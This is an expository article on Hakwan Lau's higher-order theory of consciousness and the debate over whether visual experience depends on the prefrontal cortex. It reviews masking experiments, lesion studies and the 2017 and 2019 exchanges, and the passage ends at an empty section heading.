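# Hakwan Lau, higher-order theories of consciousness and the debate over the prefrontal cortex

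## Higher-order theories and the case Lau and Rosenthal made in 2011

Higher-order theories of consciousness hold that a mental state, such as a perception, is conscious only if the mind also represents itself as being in that state. The idea has roots in John Locke and Immanuel Kant. In one of the best-known modern versions, by the philosopher David Rosenthal, this second representation is a kind of thought. Since the 2000s the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau has argued that experiments support the idea. He also argues that the second representation depends on the prefrontal cortex (PFC), the front part of the frontal lobes, which supports planning, control and judgement.

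Higher-order theories start from the observation that people seem to perceive things without being conscious of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* gives David Armstrong's example of a driver who "comes to" after a stretch on automatic pilot, with no sense of having watched the road. The driver must have been seeing, or the car would have crashed. In this debate, a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, and there was apparently nothing it was like for the driver to see that stretch of road. Higher-order theories try to explain what the driver's seeing lacked.

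When someone looks at a red square, activity in visual cortex represents the square and its colour. This is a first-order representation, because it represents the world. If the person also represents his or her own seeing of the square, that is a higher-order representation, because it represents a mental state. On a first-order theory, a representation of red can be conscious without any further representation of it, but on a higher-order theory, a person whose visual cortex registers the red has no experience of it unless he or she is also in some way aware of seeing it. Philosophers call this the transitivity principle, which holds that a mental state is conscious only if one is in some way aware of being in it.

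The principle has two qualifications. First, the awareness must not come from conscious inference. A man who works out in therapy that he wants to kill his boss knows about the desire but may still not feel it. Second, the higher-order representation is usually not conscious itself, because that would require a third representation directed at it.

Three other theories come up throughout the debate. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that many systems can use it. According to recurrent processing theory, which the philosopher Benjamin Kozuch calls "Local Recurrency Theory", loops of activity within visual cortex are enough for visual experience, given some background conditions. Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with the integrated causal power of a physical system.

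Lau received his doctorate in experimental psychology from Oxford in 2005. His curriculum vitae then lists posts at Columbia, UCLA, the University of Hong Kong and, from 2021 to 2024, the RIKEN Center for Brain Science in Japan. He became Co-Director of the Center for Neuroscience Imaging Research in South Korea on 1 September 2024, according to SKKU News' *Hakwan Lau, RIKEN Team Leader, Appointed Co-Director* (2024). His profile at the center's parent body, the Institute for Basic Science's *Hakwan Lau*, now has "Director" in its heading but still has "Co-Director" in its text.

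### Seeing well and reporting that one sees

Experiments on consciousness involve two measurements that are easy to confuse. Task performance is how well a subject detects or discriminates stimuli. Researchers often express it as d′ = μ/σ, where μ is the distance between the average internal responses to two stimuli and σ is the spread of those responses. Subjective report is what the subject says about whether, how clearly or how confidently they saw something. The two normally rise and fall together, so an experimenter who compares brain activity for seen and unseen stimuli is usually also comparing strong signals with weak ones, and cannot tell whether a difference in activity is due to awareness or to signal strength.

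*A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* recounts that Pöppel, Held and Frost first showed that patients with damage to the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, could point to stimuli in a part of the visual field where they insisted they saw nothing. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues named the phenomenon blindsight. Higher-order theorists take it as a case in which a first-order representation guides the patient's behaviour but the patient is not aware of it.

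The damage in blindsight is to primary visual cortex, far from the PFC, which seems to favour first-order theories. Lau replies that damage in one place disturbs activity elsewhere. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, cite brain imaging of a single patient with blindsight in only part of the visual field, whose PFC was more active during conscious perception than during blindsight. Researchers have also long disputed whether blindsight is unconscious or just very poor conscious vision that patients hesitate to call seeing. In a recent group of stroke patients, described in *Generalisation of training-induced recovery in occipital stroke*, performance and reported awareness correlated strongly even before training, so the classical definition of blindsight may not fit most of them.

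### The 2006 experiment

A cleaner test would use healthy people and hold performance fixed. Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, attempted this with metacontrast masking. A white square or diamond, the target, flashes on a black screen, and shortly afterwards a second figure, the mask, appears around it, touching its outline without covering it. The mask impairs perception of the target to a degree that depends on the time between the two onsets. Accuracy is high when target and mask appear together, falls as the gap grows, and then recovers, so a short gap and a long gap can give the same accuracy.

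On each trial the volunteers first chose between "diamond" and "square", then said whether they had seen the target or had guessed. Accuracy was very similar at gaps of 33 and 100 milliseconds, but at 33 milliseconds the volunteers more often said they had guessed. Lau and Passingham used the term "relative blindsight" for this difference in awareness without a difference in performance.

They then compared brain activity at the two gaps using functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a proxy for neural activity. *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (Bownds, 2006) reprints the main findings. Only the middle part of the dorsolateral PFC (area 46), on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, was more active at the long gap. Parietal cortex, which earlier studies of consciousness had implicated at least as strongly, showed no significant difference even at a lenient statistical threshold.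 When Lau and Passingham compared correct trials with incorrect ones, they found widespread activity in ventral prefrontal, premotor, parietal and temporal cortex. They suggested that some of the activity earlier researchers had linked to consciousness may have reflected getting the answer right.

Other laboratories can reproduce the behavioural effect, but its meaning is less clear. Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, repeated the procedure with 30 students and found the same pattern. Accuracy did not differ between gaps of 35 and 105 milliseconds, but reports of seeing were significantly lower at 35. They pointed out that the display looks different at the two gaps. At 35 milliseconds, the target and mask fuse into a single image, and the observer works out the shape from four small black triangles left showing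 through the mask, whereas at 105 the observer sees the shape itself. Observers may well hesitate to report seeing a shape that they inferred from the triangles.

To remove the difference, they changed the task in their second experiment, asking 22 observers to judge which side of a small grid of dots had one missing, a cue that stays the same at every gap. Wherever accuracy matched across two gaps (28 and 250 milliseconds, or 56 and 112), reported awareness matched too. In a third experiment, they asked observers whether they *thought* they saw the target, rather than whether they actually saw it. This small change considerably increased reports of seeing the target but did not change accuracy.

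Balsdon and Azzopardi took the point about wording and willingness further in *Absolute and relative blindsight*. In their replication, the effect disappeared when they measured performance with a bias-free forced-choice task or when they varied the criterion for awareness. They concluded that relative blindsight in normal observers amounts to response bias.

A higher-order theorist need not accept that this settles the matter. On Lau's own version of the theory, a perception is conscious partly because of a process that classifies sensory signals as reliable or unreliable, which requires a criterion. A shift in that criterion would then be a shift in experience. But the 2006 design cannot distinguish such a shift from a change in how readily someone *says* "seen". Jannati and Di Lollo's objection is harder to answer because, if they are right, the two conditions differ in first-order content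 despite equal accuracy, and the experiment was supposed to rule out such a difference.

### The argument of 2011

In *Empirical Support for Higher-order Theories of Conscious Awareness*, Lau and Rosenthal (2011) put performance-matched results of this kind at the centre of a general case for higher-order theories. They observe that all such theories imply that a change in the higher-order representation can change what a person is aware of, even if every first-order representation stays the same. They assume that accuracy in most tasks depends mainly on first-order representations. So if awareness changes while accuracy holds steady, the change should lie in the higher-order representations.

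Lau and Rosenthal need another premise to connect the theory to the brain, namely that first-order representations depend on early sensory areas and higher-order ones mainly on prefrontal (and parietal) cortex. They acknowledge that the higher-order view does not by itself specify this anatomy, and adopt it as an interpretation that many authors accept, including some first-order theorists. Someone could therefore keep the higher-order theory but place the higher-order representations elsewhere in the brain. Evidence that experience survives without the prefrontal cortex would show that the theory and the premise cannot both be right, but not which one is wrong.

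With the premise in place, the theories make different predictions, which Lau and Rosenthal tabulate roughly as follows.

| Theory | Can a change in the relevant prefrontal or parietal activity suffice to change awareness? | Does awareness go with capacity to perform perceptual tasks? | Does awareness go with higher functions such as cognitive control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order | Yes | No | No |
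| Global workspace | Yes | Yes, unless one adds a separate unconscious channel | Yes |
| IIT | Yes, if some of that activity belongs to the integrated "core" | No | Perhaps, for very complex tasks |
| First-order, including recurrent processing | No | Yes, as its defenders have generally assumed | No |

The second column contains the argument against global workspace theory. Both theories predict prefrontal activity when people are conscious of something, so the many scans that had found it do not favor either one. But in global workspace theory, broadcasting a signal makes it available for control and good performance, so more activity in the workspace should come with both more awareness and better performance. In the 2006 experiment, awareness and prefrontal activity rose but performance did not change. Lau and Rosenthal add that magnetic stimulation of the same region had changed subjective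 reports without impairing performance.

First-order theories do worse in the table because they get the first two columns wrong. But the entry under performance is weaker evidence against them than it appears. Lau and Rosenthal concede that first-order theorists have usually assumed a link between awareness and performance, and that this link does not always follow from first-order theories. A first-order theorist can say that awareness depends on some feature of the sensory signal that a choice between two shapes does not measure. The fused image at 33 milliseconds could be such a feature.

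IIT's row matches the higher-order row in both columns that the 2006 experiment tests, so the result gives no reason to prefer either theory. The rows match because Lau and Rosenthal read IIT as a partly prefrontal theory. They wrote that no one had firmly tied IIT's "core" system to an anatomical structure, but that in waking people it probably depended at least partly on prefrontal and parietal areas, where connections are complex. IIT's main proponents were later among the strongest critics of the prefrontal view.

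The third column concerns the function of consciousness. By 2011 experimenters had reported that stimuli people did not consciously see could influence arithmetic, the stopping of a planned response, the pursuit of goals and the detection of errors. These findings are awkward for a theory that ties awareness to cognitive control. They fit the higher-order view, but Lau and Rosenthal describe that view as neutral about function, so the opposite finding would have fit it too. Lau and Rosenthal also list as an open question why higher-order representations exist if they add so little.

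Some of their clinical evidence challenges recurrent processing theory. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome are mentally lucid but have vivid visual hallucinations, and in rare cases they have damage to primary visual cortex. If visual experience required feedback to that area, patients with this damage should not have such hallucinations. However, the damage spares part of the visual cortex, so these patients may still have first-order representations of what they hallucinate. Lau and Rosenthal also made the stronger suggestion that experience might depend entirely on the higher-order level. This raises the problem of what happens when the two levels disagree, which Lau took up again in 2019.

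### One route or two

A defender of the global workspace theory has a possible reply, which Lau and Rosenthal take from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. Suppose vision runs along two separate channels, a conscious one that passes through prefrontal cortex and an unconscious one that is perhaps subcortical. Both contribute to performance, but only the conscious channel contributes to awareness. If the conscious channel weakens and the unconscious one strengthens enough to compensate, awareness drops while accuracy stays the same.

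Lau and Rosenthal prefer a hierarchical model, in which a single route has two stages. The first stage processes the stimulus and drives the choice between square and diamond, but is not itself conscious. The second stage monitors the first and evaluates whether its signal is reliable, which determines what the person is aware of. Disturbing only the second stage would therefore change reports of awareness without changing accuracy, so the model doesn't have to assume that separate channels happen to compensate for each other.

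In 2011 the evidence for the hierarchy consisted of a few computational models and a brief early comparison by Brian Maniscalco and Lau. They published the full comparison in 2016 in *The signal processing architecture underlying subjective reports of sensory awareness*. They ran the masking task on 59 Columbia students, who each completed 800 trials over eight gaps from 0 to 116.7 milliseconds and rated visibility on a four-point scale. Maniscalco and Lau excluded 20 students, nearly all for accuracy below chance or at ceiling, and based their main analysis on the 20 of the remaining 39 who showed the strongest dissociation. In that group visibility rose roughly with accuracy, except at a gap of 16.7 milliseconds, where it was much lower than expected from accuracy.

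They fitted 26 models to the full pattern of answers and ratings: 4 with a single channel, 10 with two channels and 12 hierarchical. In the best hierarchical model, the first stage produces evidence x, and the subject picks a shape by comparing x with a criterion. The second stage rates visibility from a degraded copy of x, equal to kx plus random noise, where k lies between 0 and 1. At short gaps k is smaller, so less of the evidence reaches the second stage and visibility falls, but the choice of shape uses x before it is degraded.

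Maniscalco and Lau scored the models with Akaike weights, which reward close fit, penalise extra parameters and sum to one. The best hierarchical model had a modest lead, averaging 0.26 against 0.14 for the best dual-channel model and 0.13 for the best single-channel one, with almost the same number of parameters in each. The hierarchical class included more models than the others, but the ranking was the same when only the best model of each kind was compared.

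A second feature of the data supports the hierarchical model more strongly. The measure meta-d′ expresses how well a subject's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, on the same scale as d′. If ratings and choices draw on the same evidence, meta-d′ and d′ should be equal. The students' meta-d′ was lower than their d′ at every gap. The best single-channel model cannot produce this shortfall. A single-channel model can in principle produce it if the criteria for the ratings vary from trial to trial, but the models of this kind that Maniscalco and Lau tried fitted the data poorly overall. The best dual-channel model barely produces the shortfall, while the hierarchical model produces it naturally because its second stage adds noise of its own.

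The comparison also bears on the charge of response bias. All the models assume that subjects applied the same criteria at every gap. Maniscalco and Lau defend this assumption by noting that the gaps came in random order and that, in earlier work, people needed roughly 8 to 22 trials to shift a criterion even with warning, so it is hard to see how anyone could adopt a stricter one just for the short gaps. This does not answer Jannati and Di Lollo's worry, since a subject with a steady criterion could still rely on different cues at different gaps. Nor can a fit to ratings show where in the brain the second stage occurs; it was the 2006 scan that suggested the PFC. Maniscalco and Lau call their model agnostic even about whether that stage works by feedforward or feedback connections.

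### Attention, access and the prefrontal signal

People attend to what they see and use it to make decisions, so the prefrontal activity might reflect attention or decision-making rather than experience itself. Lau and Rosenthal discuss two studies that seem to support this, by Tse and colleagues (2005) and Kouider and colleagues (2007). Both gave subjects an unrelated task, so that they had no reason to attend to the targets, and compared visible targets with targets that a mask had made invisible. The visible targets produced more activity in visual areas but no more in the PFC.

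Lau and Rosenthal reply, first, that the magnetic stimulation that altered reports of awareness did not impair performance, as a disturbance of attention should have. Second, they say that some higher-order theories do not require more prefrontal activity for more awareness, since a weakly active monitoring process can still misclassify noise as signal. Third, the subjects in the two studies did not report on the targets, so no one knows whether they consciously saw them. Appeals to introspection do not help much, because people tend to overestimate how much they see where they are not attending.

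The first reply works well against an explanation in terms of attention, but much less well against one in terms of access, meaning the use of perceptual information in judgement and report. Stimulation that disrupted only the process by which people judge and describe what they saw would also change their reports and spare their accuracy. The second reply weakens the evidence from the 2006 scan. If low prefrontal activity is compatible with full awareness, a higher-order theorist could have explained a scan without the extra activity at 100 milliseconds, so its presence is weaker evidence than it first seemed.

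The third reply is reasonable but limited, and it creates a problem for Lau and Rosenthal. They want to use reports as proof that a subject was conscious of the target, but a subject who reports has also made a judgement about his or her own seeing, and the critic thinks the PFC is making that judgement. The 2006 experiment controls for part of this. Volunteers answered the same two questions at both gaps, so the act of answering cannot explain the difference. The experiment cannot control for the content of the judgement, because the difference was that volunteers answered "seen" more often at one gap than at the other. Lau and Rosenthal called their arguments "not conclusive", mainly because experiments that match performance are so hard to build, but even a perfect match would not solve the problem of access.

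## The 2017 dispute over whether experience needs the prefrontal cortex

On 4 October 2017 the *Journal of Neuroscience* published two papers on opposite sides of the question. *Should a few null findings falsify prefrontal theories of conscious perception?* (Odegaard, Knight and Lau, 2017) defended the prefrontal view, partly from Robert Knight's experience of testing patients with frontal damage. *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back …?* (Boly, Massimini and colleagues, 2017) argued against it. Boly's co-authors included Giulio Tononi, who devised IIT, and Christof Koch, one of its best-known supporters, but the group based its case on evidence from patients, brain stimulation and scans rather than on theory.

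Boly and colleagues are looking for the neural correlate of consciousness (NCC), the minimal neural mechanisms jointly sufficient for a conscious percept. A content-specific NCC suffices for one kind of content, such as faces or colours, and the full NCC is all of these together. They call anything that supports experience without determining its content a background condition. Background conditions include blood flow, the brainstem's arousal systems, and attention and working memory when these only make some content more likely to become conscious. Boly and colleagues place the NCC in a "posterior hot zone" of temporal, parietal and occipital cortex. They suspect that most of the PFC contributes nothing directly to experience, though they allow that a few prefrontal regions may contribute feelings of reflection or value. Their definitions slightly favour their view, because a prefrontal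 process that acted on every kind of visual content alike could easily be classed as a background condition.

### The old surgical cases

Boly and colleagues conclude that the prefrontal cortex is not necessary for consciousness, because some patients have lost much of both frontal lobes and gone on talking and seeing, apparently as before. The best known is Patient A, whose case Richard Brickner described in 1936 and 1952. After surgery, A toured the Neurological Institute in a party of five that included two distinguished neurologists, and for more than an hour nobody noticed anything unusual. Patient KM, whom Donald Hebb and Wilder Penfield described in 1940, had surgery on both frontal lobes for epilepsy, and his IQ went up afterwards. Boly and colleagues also cite a young man who fell on an iron spike that went through both frontal lobes. He later married, raised two children, worked,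 and never complained of trouble with perception.

Odegaard, Knight and Lau reply that the surgeons left more of the PFC intact than this implies. Brickner's own pictures of A's brain show that large parts of the right PFC remained. Hebb and Penfield wrote that they had removed about a third of KM's frontal lobes, and their diagram shows that much of the superior frontal gyrus and the back of the middle frontal gyrus survived. Other psychosurgical patients in this literature also had only part of the PFC removed.

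This reply works against the claim that people can be conscious with no PFC at all. It works less well if the theory depends on one particular part of the PFC. Boly and colleagues list area 46 as damaged on both sides in A, KM and the man with the spike, and it was the region that stood out in Lau and Passingham's 2006 scan. The lists may be inaccurate, as the pictures of A suggest. But if they are roughly right for even one patient, a defender of the prefrontal view has to say that the relevant process is spread more widely. In *Minority reports*, a defence of prefrontal theories, Michel and Morales (2019) say that conscious representations may be distributed across the PFC. They admit that theorists speak of "the PFC" as a whole because they do not know which mechanisms within it matter. That makes the theory harder to refute with real patients, since almost nobody loses the whole PFC.

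The cases are also weak evidence because conversation shows that a patient is conscious but is a poor test of how much he or she sees. A modest loss of visual experience would probably go unnoticed in a dinner guest, and might have gone unnoticed in A.

### Patients who do not respond

Knight has tested patients with near-complete damage to the lateral PFC on both sides. Odegaard, Knight and Lau report that such patients often seem almost wholly disconnected from the world and unaware of it. By contrast, people who lose both occipital lobes may be blind, and people with damage to both parietal lobes may fail to combine an object's features, but both groups stay alert and deal with their surroundings. On this account, the general capacity for conscious contact with the world depends more on the front of the brain than on the back.

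Published descriptions of these frontal patients are rare and hard to interpret, because the patients usually cannot take part in formal testing. Someone who does not respond may be unconscious, or may be conscious but have no drive to act. Boly and colleagues point to akinetic mutism, which can follow damage to the inner surfaces of the frontal lobes. Patients with the condition follow the examiner with their eyes but obey no commands, and those who recover typically say that they were conscious but lacked the motivation to respond. A more recent case report, *Unconsciousness or unresponsiveness in Akinetic Mutism?*, describes a patient with large lesions of this kind whose long unresponsiveness and disorganised brain waves fitted a diagnosis of vegetative state, in which patients are awake but show no sign of awareness. According to the report, akinetic mutism makes diagnosis from behaviour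 less sensitive.

The memories of recovered patients do not fully rule out that Knight's patients lacked experience. His patients had lateral rather than medial damage, and only people who recover can describe what it was like. But unresponsiveness alone is weak evidence that experience is absent.

Boly and colleagues have their own evidence from unresponsive patients. Among patients with head injuries, 98% of those still in a vegetative state a year later had lesions in the posterior corpus callosum, the back part of the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. These lesions were associated with a 214-fold risk of a permanent vegetative state. About half of the patients had frontal lesions early on, but these did not predict who would recover.

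These numbers are large, but they describe prognosis. Surgeons have cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy, and the patients woke up conscious, so losing these fibres cannot by itself abolish consciousness. The lesion is presumably a sign of a more violent injury that also damaged much of the rest of the brain. Boly and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for widespread posterior damage because broad lesions of the posterior cortex on both sides are extremely rare. The comparison with frontal lesions is more useful, because if the PFC were as important as Lau's side thinks, one might expect damage there to help predict recovery, although a lesion that spares most of the PFC need not.

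### Three controlled studies

Both sides cite *Causal role of prefrontal cortex in the threshold for access to consciousness* (Del Cul, Dehaene and colleagues, 2009). The researchers showed patients with limited prefrontal lesions a brief target followed by a mask, and measured both what the patients could discriminate and what they said they saw. The patients had a higher threshold for seeing than other participants, especially after damage to the left anterior PFC, and the difference remained regardless of how the experimenters directed attention. The lesions impaired subjective reports more than performance. When patients reported seeing the target, they performed about as well as the other participants.

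Odegaard, Knight and Lau argue that a prefrontal theory predicts the larger effect on reports. Boly and colleagues stress that the threshold rose only slightly, for stimuli lasting 16 milliseconds, and that patients still experienced the stimuli. They therefore classify these prefrontal regions as background conditions.

The result supports a causal role for the PFC, but many things can raise a threshold, including dirty glasses. Since performance fell too, the patients may have had a weaker sensory signal, perhaps because the PFC normally amplifies it. Del Cul and colleagues explained their data with a two-route model of the kind Dehaene had offered in defence of the global workspace, so even on their interpretation, the data do not support a higher-order theory in particular.

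Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, held performance constant. Subjects saw two circles filled with dots for 0.7 seconds, chose the one with more dots and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The program made the comparison harder after two right answers in a row and easier after a mistake, which kept everyone at about 65% correct. In a second task, subjects picked out words they had memorised. Fleming and colleagues divided meta-d′ by d′. A ratio of 1 means confidence is as informative as performance allows.

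| Group | Number | Correct on dots | Mean confidence on dots | meta-d′/d′, dots | meta-d′/d′, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior PFC lesions | 7 | 65.9% | 3.91 | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe lesions | 11 | 65.6% | 3.83 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| No lesion | 19 | 64.6% | 4.15 | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The frontal patients' ratio for dots was roughly half that of the healthy group, which is the "up to 50%" impairment that Odegaard, Knight and Lau cite. Their ratio for words was normal, so they could still use a confidence scale. The difference for dots was clear when they were compared with the healthy group (p = 0.001) but borderline when they were compared with the other patients (p = 0.059 on one test and 0.044 on another). Because there were seven frontal patients, whose lesions also extended into other parts of the PFC, the study provides little evidence about exactly where the deficit arises.

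In the remaining study, Rounis and colleagues (2010) applied magnetic pulses over the dorsolateral PFC on both sides in healthy volunteers. The volunteers' visibility ratings then predicted less well whether their answers were correct, though their performance did not drop. Lau and Rosenthal had relied on this result in 2011. Bor and colleagues (2017) failed to reproduce it in two experiments, one comparing separate groups and the other comparing each volunteer with and without effective stimulation. They had excluded volunteers whose answers they judged unsuitable for this kind of analysis. When those volunteers were included, an impairment appeared, but Bor and colleagues dismissed it as invalid. Members of Lau's group replied that the exclusions had made a real effect harder to detect without better protecting against a false one. Because the effect depends on which volunteers are excluded,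 it is weak evidence for either side. The results from the patients Fleming and colleagues tested are better evidence that the PFC matters for perceptual metacognition.

### From confidence to experience

Even a well-established loss of metacognition is evidence about consciousness only if confidence and experience are connected. Odegaard, Knight and Lau do not equate the two, but they suggest that consciously experiencing an object probably involves at least a minimal sense of certainty that something is there. On this view, a person without any such certainty would not have the experience.

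Even if that is right, the patients in the 2014 study still had plenty of certainty. Their average confidence was close to everyone else's, but they had lost the match between confidence and accuracy from one trial to the next. They were rating their confidence about which of two circles held more dots, and the dots were white on black at full contrast, so there is no reason to think the patients failed to see them. Fleming and colleagues say that they did not design the study to investigate visibility or conscious access, and that visibility and confidence can probably vary separately.

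In Lau's version of the higher-order theory, a perception is conscious because some process classifies the sensory signal as reliable. If that process became noisier, it should let some bad signals through and block some good ones. Experience could then become erratic while average confidence stayed the same. If so, patients should sometimes miss things in plain view or see things that are not there, but the dot task did not test for either.

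Kozuch (2023), in *A Legion of Lesions*, makes this point against theories on which the higher-order state is a thought. If the brain area that produces such thoughts fails, the patient should stop experiencing the visual states it no longer represents. This would leave gaps like the blind spots, colour blindness or motion blindness that follow damage to the visual system, but Kozuch finds no such gaps after prefrontal damage. Lau's own theory is not strictly one of these theories, but Kozuch thinks it is still vulnerable.

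Defenders of the prefrontal view have two explanations for why patients with prefrontal damage don't report gaps in their experience. The first is that the damage might also destroy the ability to notice the gaps. This has some support, since Boly and colleagues mention that people with severe loss of colour vision are sometimes unaware of it. Still, a patient with a large gap should bump into things or fail an eye test, unless unconscious vision is enough to prevent this. The second explanation is that the brain compensates for the damage. Odegaard, Knight and Lau note that frontal and parietal networks reorganise after one-sided damage, and that such damage sometimes has little effect even on working memory, a textbook prefrontal function. Experimenters can avoid compensation by inactivating a region with a drug and testing immediately. In rats, inactivating the orbital part of the PFC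 disturbed confidence but not the ability to tell smells apart. That fits the compensation explanation, but it is another result about confidence rather than experience.

### Contents at the back, presence at the front

Some of the most direct evidence for Boly's side comes from electrical stimulation during neurosurgery. Stimulating early visual areas makes patients see flashes. Stimulating other posterior regions produces apparent motion, touch, an intention to move or the feeling of leaving one's body, and stimulating the right fusiform gyrus disrupts the perception of faces. Stimulating most of the frontal cortex can interrupt a task or cause a movement, but it seldom changes what the patient experiences. Boly and colleagues report exceptions. Patients have had complex hallucinations after stimulation of the middle and inferior frontal gyri, which the researchers suspect came from the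 current's effects elsewhere in the network, and stimulation of the cingulate cortex has evoked intrusive thoughts and a will to persevere.

Dream research also suggests that experience depends on the back of the cortex rather than the prefrontal cortex (PFC). Francesca Siclari and colleagues woke sleepers and asked whether they had just been experiencing anything. Activity in a posterior region distinguished dreaming from dreamless sleep, and in the non-REM stages it let the experimenters predict the answer with 85% accuracy before waking the sleeper. Activity at the back of the cortex, but not at the front, also predicted whether a dream contained faces, places, movement or speech. Michel and Morales reply that a range of studies, including Siclari's, found increased prefrontal activity during dreams, most often in the medial PFC and sometimes in the dorsolateral part. That activity may,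 however, have a function other than making the dream conscious.

Odegaard, Knight and Lau also deny that the PFC lacks specific content, an impression they attribute to the limits of functional MRI. Single prefrontal neurons respond to mixtures of features, and neighbouring neurons to different mixtures, so a method that averages over many thousands of them will miss most of what they encode. Finer analyses have recovered perceptual content from prefrontal scans, although one of the results Odegaard and colleagues cite lost significance after correction for multiple tests. Recordings from individual neurons are more convincing. Mante and colleagues (2013) had monkeys judge either the colour or the motion of a cloud of dots, and could decode the ignored feature from PFC activity almost as well as the judged one.

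The same mixing may explain why stimulation has so little effect. A current that drives thousands of neurons with unrelated preferences is unlikely to produce one clear image. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that stimulation can provide little evidence against the prefrontal view and so can't support it either.

Much of this evidence concerns a point that Lau's side does not dispute. Boly and colleagues ask which tissue specifies the contents of experience, such as a face or a patch of red, whereas Lau and his co-authors ask what makes a perception subjectively present to someone who could perhaps have done the task without experiencing it. On the higher-order view, visual cortex may represent the face and the PFC may determine whether the person is aware of seeing it. Michel and Morales accept that posterior activity predicts what people are conscious of, but say this does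 not show that it makes them conscious of it. Similarly, finding information about the ignored colour in a monkey's PFC does not show that the monkey experienced that colour.

But the two sides still disagree. If the mechanisms that make up an NCC are jointly sufficient for a percept and all lie at the back of the brain, then, given the background conditions, the percept should be conscious whatever the PFC is doing. Lau's side denies this. Boly's group could avoid the conflict by counting the prefrontal process as a background condition, but they would then concede most of what Lau wants.

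### Taking away the report

Most experiments that found prefrontal activity during conscious perception also asked people to report what they saw, so the activity might come from reporting rather than from the experience. Frässle and colleagues (2014) tried to separate the two with binocular rivalry, in which each eye gets a different image and experience alternates between them. In one condition people reported each switch, and in the other they only watched while the experimenters inferred the switches from eye movements and pupil size. Frontal activity at the switches fell sharply when people did not report them. Boly and colleagues emphasise that the differences in occipital and parietal regions remained.

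Michel and Morales point out that parts of the superior and inferior frontal gyri still look active in the published brain images from the condition without reports. They also question what a switch can show, since rivalry continues even when both images are invisible. Brascamp and colleagues (2015) showed each eye a different cloud of moving dots. The clouds looked the same, so nobody noticed the switches, and prefrontal activity did not rise. Michel and Morales take this as a sign that the PFC follows conscious changes, but the result is equally expected if the PFC follows changes that people notice and think about.

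More sensitive recordings did pick up prefrontal signals without reports. Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2012) recorded from single neurons in the lateral PFC of monkeys that simply looked at a screen. The neurons fired more when the monkey presumably perceived their preferred image than when a flash to the other eye suppressed it. Noy and colleagues (2015) placed electrodes on the surface of patients' brains and found activity related to awareness in frontal and parietal areas without a report, though it was less than a third as strong as the signal in visual areas. Both 2017 papers cite this last experiment, Odegaard, Knight and Lau because the frontal signal survived, and Boly and colleagues because visual cortex responded quickly to the seen stimulus while the task altered the frontal response. These descriptions are compatible, and the weakness of the frontal signal doesn't count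 against either side's theory, because neither predicts how strong the signal should be.

Patients and monkeys can still notice an image and wonder about it when they don't have to report what they see, so prefrontal activity during passive viewing may not be what makes the image conscious.

Michel and Morales have a further answer to the argument from report. In nearly all ordinary experiments, including the 2006 one, people report on every trial, so reporting should cancel out when seen and unseen trials are compared. Michael Pitts and colleagues had replied that someone who saw the stimulus must hold it in memory until the report, whereas someone who saw nothing has nothing to remember. Michel and Morales think this underestimates unconscious memory. Salti and colleagues (2015) could decode the location of an unseen target from brain activity for up to 800 milliseconds, partly from the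 dorsolateral PFC, and people used that information to guess correctly. The finding helps Michel and Morales against Pitts, but it also raises a problem for their own position, because it means that content in the PFC can be unconscious.

Many tasks also require subjects to remember only whether there was a stimulus. Merten and Nieder (2012) trained monkeys to detect a faint stimulus and then wait, without knowing which movement would mean "yes". During the wait, some prefrontal neurons fired for "seen" and others for "not seen". While the stimulus was on the screen, only the "seen" neurons responded. Michel and Morales conclude that this early response is not preparation for a report. De Lafuente and Romo (2005) similarly found that frontal activity followed monkeys' judgements in a touch task. The activity was almost the same when a light had already indicated which button to press.

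These experiments make it unlikely that the prefrontal signal reflects only planning an answer, but they do not separate experience from the decision that a stimulus was present. Odegaard, Knight and Lau hold that such decisions are part of perception. On the posterior view, the monkey could have felt or seen the stimulus before a decision formed in its PFC.

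## The 2019 restatement by Brown, Lau and LeDoux

Some of the disagreement in 2017 was about what higher-order theories claim. In their 2019 paper, *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, Brown, Lau and LeDoux tried to correct what they saw as misunderstandings. The paper contains no new experiments. Richard Brown is a philosopher with his own higher-order theory, and Joseph LeDoux is a neuroscientist who studies emotion.

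Brown and colleagues first address the objection that the theory makes consciousness too intellectual. If consciously seeing red requires a thought like "I see red", a baby may seem too unsophisticated to do it. They reply that the thought arises automatically, without apparent inference, and that on some versions of the theory it is only the output of a monitoring mechanism the person knows nothing about. Introspection is a further, more active step. Critics also object that an ordinary scene has too much detail for anyone to have a thought about each part. Comparisons such as "x is bluer than y" might cover a lot of detail with few thoughts, but Brown and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much processing this would take.

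They also deny that consciousness is the same thing as metacognition or confidence. People are usually aware of rating their confidence but unaware of the higher-order states that the theory describes. Experimenters use confidence ratings because magnetic stimulation of the PFC affects them, which suggests that consciousness and metacognition share mechanisms. Many higher-order theorists still regard a verbal report of awareness as better evidence than confidence. Separating confidence from consciousness protects the theory if people turn out to have accurate confidence about things they did not consciously see. But it also makes the 2014 lesion study less useful to Lau, since the patients had lost only the accuracy of their confidence.

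The third correction is that the theory is "not about PFC per se". Brown and colleagues still expect the PFC to play a key role, but they do not expect more prefrontal activity to mean more consciousness, so they see no problem in scans that show less prefrontal activity during dreams or psychedelic states. They also suggest that the higher-order network may be a group of areas that changes with the situation, or may extend into the parietal and temporal lobes.

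All this makes the theory harder to refute with evidence about the PFC. Lau and Rosenthal had already conceded in 2011 that the theory does not specify where in the brain higher-order states occur, and the 2019 paper goes further. But prefrontal findings then also support the theory less, because the 2006 scan is evidence for it only if higher-order states depend on the PFC. The theory remains testable in principle. Brown and colleagues propose stimulating higher-order regions while recording from first-order ones, to find out whether experience can change when first-order activity does not.

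### Three accounts of the higher-order state

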